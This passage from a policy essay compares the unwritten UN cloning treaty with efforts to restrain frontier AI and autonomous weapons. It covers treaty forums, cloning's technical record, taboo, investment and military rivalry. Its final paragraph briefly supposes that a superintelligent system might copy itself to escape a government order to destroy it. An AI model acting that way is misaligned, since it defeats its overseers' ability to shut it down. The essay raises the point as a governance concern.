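| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | The General Assembly called a conference, which adopted the text by vote | All nine nuclear-armed states |

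The Mine Ban Treaty is the most encouraging of the three. More than 160 countries joined, they destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, even among countries that had not joined. But a treaty without the main military powers is vulnerable when its members feel threatened by one of them. After the invasion of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided that they could no longer give up mines, because Russia was using them and was not bound by the treaty. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had all left by early 2026, and Finland is now leading the call for human control of AI.

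The same pressure would probably be stronger for autonomous weapons. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may be almost identical to one that doesn't, apart from its software. A member that lost confidence in the treaty could therefore rearm quickly, and other members would struggle to tell whether it had already done so. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, recognised the difficulty in September when he said the rules must assure states that restraint will not harm their security.

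Staying in the CCW also has a drawback, since armies are buying and using these weapons while the talks continue. The supporters could reasonably use the next two years to finish a detailed text that most states would sign. If Russia or the United States blocks it in 2028, the supporters could take it to the General Assembly and would not need to start again.

This would work less well for frontier AI. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, more than a hundred countries gave up mines they had or might have bought, whereas most frontier training takes place in two countries.

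### Who sponsors and who can block

The three sets of talks compare as follows.

| | Cloning, 2001 to 2005 | Human control of AI, 2026 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the technology | Britain, China, Japan, South Korea, the United States and others | Mainly the United States and China | The United States, Russia, China, Israel, Ukraine and a growing number of others |
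| Main sponsors | France, Germany and Belgium for a narrow ban; Costa Rica and the United States for a comprehensive one | Finland and Norway, then France and Britain | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama |
| How opponents can stop a treaty | By winning a vote, or by refusing to join | By refusing to join | By a single objection |
| Outcome so far | A non-binding declaration | Two non-binding declarations and a proposed compact | Two more years of talks |

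Some countries appear in more than one column, and they haven't always held the same view of consensus. In 2003 Belgium, Brazil and Mexico voted to postpone the cloning treaty, and Belgium argued that a global treaty needed general agreement. In 2026 all three wanted to start negotiating on autonomous weapons despite opposition from major military powers. Governments tend to value consensus when they expect to lose a vote. The change also has a better justification, because most states at the weapons talks want the same treaty, whereas the cloning majority was divided between two.

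The sponsors of the AI initiatives resemble Costa Rica's camp more than they resemble France and Germany, because most of them have no frontier laboratory to restrain. The Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is a partial exception because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML. However, neither declaration mentions using control over the supply of ASML's equipment to enforce anything.

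The largest difference is in what the capable states reject. Britain, China, Japan and South Korea refused to give up research cloning but were willing to ban cloned births. The United States opposed the narrow treaty because it wanted a broader ban. Every country that might have produced a cloned child therefore agreed on banning cloned births, and the narrow treaty was possible if the states seeking a comprehensive ban had accepted it.

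The American government rejects any "globalist scheme" to control frontier AI, so France and Germany's method of narrowing the subject until everyone can agree would not satisfy it, even if a treaty covered only the biggest training runs. The weapons talks have stalled for a similar reason, as Russia sees no need for new law. A change of government could matter more than better drafting. Spain switched sides on cloning after an election, and the next American presidential election is in November 2028, the year the CCW talks are due to finish.

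The capable states may still agree on a small area. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was non-binding and came from the previous American administration, but neither country wanted to give AI that control. Amodei's proposal on biological weapons has the same advantage, because the United States, China and Russia all belong to the treaty that already forbids such weapons. A rule against letting AI help make them could be the nearest equivalent to the ban on cloned births. It would reduce a serious danger, though it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

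### When a declaration leads to a treaty

Governments often defend a declaration as a first step toward a treaty, and sometimes it is one. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted a declaration against torture without a vote. Two years later it asked the UN Commission on Human Rights to turn the declaration into a draft convention, and in 1984 it adopted the Convention against Torture.

The 2005 declaration on human cloning did not lead to a treaty. A divided General Assembly adopted an ambiguous text and gave nobody the task of continuing the work. The earlier declaration on torture defined what it condemned, and all states accepted it, so the drafters of the torture convention had a text to build on and instructions to do so.

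AI already has a declaration that did not lead to a treaty. Perspektif notes that in November 2023 the United States and China both signed a statement at Bletchley Park saying that managing the risks of advanced models requires international cooperation. The signatories agreed that the risks were serious but did not say what any of them would have to stop doing. Less than three years later, the American president told the UN that he rejected international control.

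The 2026 texts are somewhat more specific, but they assign follow-up work unevenly. The September call describes an institution but does not assign anyone to design it. The Paris Declaration sets many tasks for companies and evaluators, but none involves drafting a treaty. The CCW's members have a forum and a date, but they have not agreed that the result will be binding. Britain will have the chance to do better at the G20 in 2027. If the leaders there adopt principles on human control, they could also ask a named group of officials to design the institution that Finland and Norway proposed, with a deadline. If the United States refuses even that, Britain will have little reason to keep delaying its own law.

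## Why no cloned child has been confirmed, and whether AI restraint could work the same way

The UN never wrote its cloning treaty, yet nearly 30 years after Dolly nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. A secret birth is possible but unlikely, because too many people would have had to keep quiet. Cloning a person is difficult and dangerous, few people seem to want a clone, and most scientists and members of the public find the idea repugnant. Bans may also have helped, and people who want governments to hold back AI sometimes credit them for the absence of clones. How good a model cloning is for AI depends on which of these obstacles mattered most.

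### Two monkeys from 80 embryos

Until 2013, technical difficulty alone could explain the absence of human clones. Human eggs that had received a new nucleus divided a few times and then stopped. One reason, according to Vice's *20 Years After Dolly the Sheep, We're No Closer to Cloning Humans*, is that proteins needed for cell division sit very close to the chromosomes in primate eggs, so removing the chromosomes tends to remove or destroy the proteins too.

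*Human embryonic stem cells derived by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, by Tachibana, Amato and colleagues, reported in May 2013 the first real stem cells from cloned human embryos, nine years after Hwang's fraudulent claim. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon had practised on more than 1,000 monkey eggs and found that caffeine kept the human eggs from activating too early. The team needed 15 eggs from one donor to make one cell line but only five from another donor, according to Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning*. It did not implant any of the embryos. Mitalipov had tried for more than a decade to clone a monkey without success, and his colleague Masahito Tachibana thought their method could not produce a human baby.

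Researchers in China announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly in January 2018. The Stanford law professor Greely (2020) reports in *Human reproductive cloning* that about 80 embryos led to six pregnancies and two births. Later attempts have had mixed results.

| Monkeys and year of publication | Cloned embryos transferred | Live births |
|---|---|---|
| Crab-eating macaques, 2018 | About 80 | 2 |
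| Gene-edited crab-eating macaques, 2019 | 325 | 5 |
| Rhesus macaques, usual method, 2024 | 484 | 1, which died within a day |
| Rhesus macaques, placental cells replaced, 2024 | 11, out of 113 created | 1, still alive after two years |
| Marmosets, 2025 | 55 | None |

The 2019 figures are from Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, and the marmoset figures are from Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues (2025), in *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts using improved somatic cell*. Scientists calculate success rates in different ways. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* gives Dolly's as either 0.36% or 3.4%, depending on whether the count includes unused embryos. The rate is 1 to 3% for most species other than cattle, according to Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection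 and trophoblast replacement application in monkey somatic cell nuclear*. Business Insider gives 10 to 20% for mammals generally, but that range is correct only for cattle.

If human cloning worked as well as the 2018 monkey experiment, a clinic would have to transfer about 40 embryos for each birth. If each embryo took five to 15 eggs, as each line of cells did in Oregon, the clinic would need 200 to 600 eggs. Transferring two embryos to each woman would also require about 20 women willing to carry pregnancies that would mostly fail. A rich person could pay for this, but it would be harder to find the women and a doctor willing to put them at risk. The cloning researcher Jose Cibelli told Business Insider that anyone who tried would hurt either the baby or the woman carrying it.

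The odds of a cloned embryo surviving to birth are improving, though. Cloned embryos fail partly because chemical marks left over from the body cell keep necessary genes switched off, and partly because the placenta develops badly. Liao and colleagues dealt with the placenta by moving the inner cells of a cloned rhesus embryo, which become the fetus, into the outer shell of a fertilised one, which becomes the placenta. *Efficient Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer by Overcoming Both Pre‐ and Post‐Implantation Epigenetic* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar replacement in mice, combined with treatments that remove the leftover marks. About 30% of the reconstructed embryos developed to term, against about 1% with the conventional method. If this worked in people, cloning would waste far fewer pregnancies, although the rhesus version uses up a fertilised embryo for every clone.

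The difficulty of cloning also does not explain why people stopped announcing plans to clone a person. In the years after Dolly, when nobody could clone even a monkey, the physicist Richard Seed, the fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, and Clonaid all said they would do it. By 2020 scientists had cloned human embryos and monkeys, but Greely knew of nobody who had announced a new attempt.

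### Few customers

Greely gave one possible answer in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, where he said there was "no good reason" to make human clones. A clone would have its own personality, so a parent who wanted a dead child back would get a different child who looked the same. Public interest had also shifted to gene editing, which offers the more exciting prospect of an improved child.

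Yamanaka's reprogrammed cells also weakened the medical reason for cloning embryos. When the Oregon team succeeded, the stem cell researcher Miodrag Stojkovic said he was mainly surprised that anyone was still doing this work. Stem cell research was never a reason to produce children, but if it had kept relying on cloned embryos, many more people would have learned the technique, and anyone trying to clone a child would now have more specialists to hire than the few who exist.

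Some demand for copies exists. Vice reported that by 2016 one company had cloned about 800 dogs in a decade, and Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* (2016) reported that a South Korean scientist was charging $100,000 for a cloned pet. Greely adds that there are still grieving parents and that there are more self-absorbed billionaires than before. Weak demand can explain why there is no human cloning industry, but it doesn't fully explain why no rich eccentric has tried to clone a person.

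### Taboo, law and how to tell them apart

The scientists best able to clone a person have shown no wish to do so. Futurism reports that the Chinese team that cloned the monkeys said "social ethics would by no means allow that practice". China's rules at the time carried no criminal penalty for cloning a person, so the team was doing more than describing the law. But the procedure was also very dangerous, and a careful scientist would have refused for that reason alone.

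Law has had some direct effect, but a limited one. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after American regulators stopped its work, and a determined group could move to one of the many countries that have never banned cloning.

Each explanation implies something that researchers could look for.

| Main obstacle | What it would lead one to expect | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and danger | More attempts as methods improve | No known increase after the successes of 2013 and 2018 |
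| Weak demand | Few requests, even where cloning is legal | Antinori's group claimed 200 couples, but nobody checked |
| Taboo | Specialists refuse even when the work is legal, safe and well paid | Specialists have refused, but the work was never safe |
| National law | Attempts gather in countries without a ban | None known, even in Russia after its moratorium lapsed |

The clearest evidence is against law as the main cause. If only statutes held people back, we would expect someone to have tried in a country without them. Danger and weak demand together explain most of the record, and the effect of taboo is hard to separate from that of danger while cloning remains so risky. An anonymous survey could help separate them by asking embryologists whether they would clone a person if it were legal and as safe as ordinary IVF. Fertility clinics could also disclose how often patients ask for cloning.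 The best test would come if the mouse results carried over to primates. If doctors still refused to clone people, taboo would explain much more of the restraint.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

Gene editing is a rough comparison because it faced much the same opposition as cloning. Most scientists considered it far too early to edit an embryo that would become a child. The European convention to which the cloning protocol belongs forbids changes that descendants would inherit, though many other countries had weak laws or none. Yet He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins in November 2018, six years after scientists described the editing tool CRISPR, and a third edited child was born some months later. No one had verifiably cloned a person by then, more than 20 years after Dolly.

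The most likely reason for the difference is that He Jiankui's project was much easier. He could edit embryos in a dish and have them implanted as in ordinary IVF, so he needed a few willing couples rather than dozens of surrogates. He could also offer the couples a medical reason to take part, because he was trying to make their children resistant to HIV. Neither taboo nor law stopped him once the technique was simple and he could persuade himself that it was useful. This is only one case, but it suggests that the same taboo would not have stopped everyone who wanted to clone a child if cloning had been as easy.

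Taboo and law did matter afterwards. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and Greely thinks the three-year prison sentence may have deterred some ambitious young scientists who expect to be hailed eventually as modern Galileos. But Greely also suspects it may just have taught them to be more careful about where they work.

He Jiankui hid his gene-editing project and used a forged ethics approval, whereas the people building the most capable AI systems work openly for large companies that pay them very well. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them asked for an international way to slow AI development, so a professional norm may be starting to form. But an AI researcher who refuses to work on stronger models may have to give up a career, while an embryologist gives up very little by refusing to clone a person.

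### Is cloning a precedent?

The UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning binds nobody, and the only bans with legal force are national laws and the European protocol. Some supporters of an AI pause have wrongly written that the world banned human cloning through the declaration. A campaigner who believes that a declaration stopped cloning may expect another one to stop superintelligence.

The organisers of the 2023 pause letter have not relied much on cloning as a precedent. They listed it in a footnote, but nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), they answered a question about precedents by citing the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules for resuming most of them. Their halt is a better precedent for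 a six-month pause than cloning is, because it was temporary and the scientists doing the work supported it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, draws on nuclear arms control, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These are closer to AI than cloning is, because governments had to give up things they were already making or using.

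The best-known exchange about cloning itself followed a 2023 essay in which Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite AI pause would probably fail without a worldwide police state. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes this prediction. A supporter of a pause asked him how many human clones had been born without such a state. Barnett replied that several well-funded companies were already trying to build general AI, and that as far as he knew this had never been true of human cloning. He also thought that AI would bring larger benefits sooner, and that few people were as disgusted by GPT-4 as by cloning. The chips used for AI also run video games, which nobody wants to ban.

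Barnett's point about companies is his best, and it has become stronger since. He also made a rougher argument about cost. He estimated that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training a general AI would eventually cost about $1 million, and anyone could then copy the AI. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in just under four years. His critic answered that governments would only have to restrict large concentrations of chips at first, which would give them time to halt hardware development and give people time to get used to lower limits. That could work if the limits arrived soon and also slowed research, but Barnett's forecast comes closer to being right the longer governments wait.

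*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues against the police state prediction by pointing out that tighter regulation made new nuclear power stations uneconomic in the United States for decades without turning the country into a tyranny. The essay also argues that an industry crushed by regulation often does not move elsewhere, because innovation usually depends on one or a few places. Nuclear power is a more useful comparison for AI than cloning, because it was a large industry with a great deal to lose. But utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and a country that stopped building reactors did not fear that a rival's reactors would dominate it. The essay also counts the absence of cloned soldiers as restraint, but this is a weak example because few armies can have been tempted to create them.

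### Technologies that seemed inevitable

Human cloning "has seemed inevitable" since Dolly, according to Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human*. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, discusses technologies that people once called inevitable and then delayed or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, and governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The bomb Edward Teller planned, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

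Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss. People remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop better than the weapons that were never built. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when politics or fear of the risks stopped its development. He therefore thinks that pessimists underestimate how often restraint happens.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, but says that many need much further analysis. Even a perfect list of successes could not show how often restraint works, because that would also require a list of the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. The reasons for restraint also vary greatly. We can learn little about restraining a profitable technology from one that engineers dropped because it cost too much.

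In one of his cases, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The mistaken belief that the UN banned cloning may have deterred a few people in the same way. A similar mistake about AI law would be unlikely to deter a company with its own legal department.

Maas is not optimistic about restraint in AI. He writes that restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The public disliked cloning, which earned only a little money, from pets and livestock. Several companies compete in AI, and they can sell each new model while they work on the next.

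### Three trillion dollars and a few hundred couples

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

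There is no comparable figure for cloned children, because no legitimate business sells them. If the 200 couples that Antinori's group claimed had each paid $100,000, the price of a cloned pet, the group would have taken in $20 million. The technology companies' commitments are 150,000 times as large, and would still be 15,000 times as large if each couple had paid $1 million. Commitments are not the same as sales, but adjusting for the difference would not come close to closing the gap.

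Who opposes a ban depends partly on who would lose money from it. Fertility clinics lost almost nothing when governments banned cloned births, so they had no reason to fight. A halt to frontier AI would threaten the plans of some of the world's largest companies, along with their lenders and chip suppliers. The companies would lose less if they could keep using their data centres to run existing models, which is one argument for a ban that exempts those models. Large investments also make the companies easier to regulate, because Microsoft can't quietly move its data centres overseas the way Clonaid could move to the Bahamas.

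Demand for superintelligence might also fall if something else offered the same benefits, as happened when reprogrammed cells removed much of the need for cloned embryos. Specialised AI tools might provide many of the medical discoveries people hope for. But they would not give a company a system that can do almost any job, or reassure a government that its rival was not building one.

Military rivalry is another large difference between cloning and AI. A government that cloned its best soldier would wait about 18 years for a recruit who might not want to serve. AI can already help an army find weaknesses in an enemy's computers and sort through intelligence, and both the United States and China fear falling behind. Each would have good reason to fear a secret AI programme in the other country, but not a secret cloning programme, so an AI agreement would need far more verification than a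 cloning treaty.

### When one violation is too many

A cloned baby might be born with severe defects, and the woman carrying it might be injured, but the harm would mostly be limited to them. The birth would not make the next clone much easier to produce, and other countries would have no strong reason to copy it. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, include human extinction among the dangers of building superintelligence too early. Even if extinction is unlikely, a ban that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts might be useless for superintelligence, though it would be an excellent result for cloning.

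An AI violation may be hard to reverse, even though a government could order an AI destroyed and no decent government would destroy a cloned child. The bill from Sanders and Casar, according to its summary, provides for officials to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But a developer or a thief could already have copied the model to computers that the officials don't know about, and a system able to plan humanity's disempowerment might well copy itself. The Chinese court could punish He after the children were born and still hope to discourage the next scientist, but even the bill's 20-year sentence would help only if it deterred people beforehand or if inspectors found the project before it succeeded.
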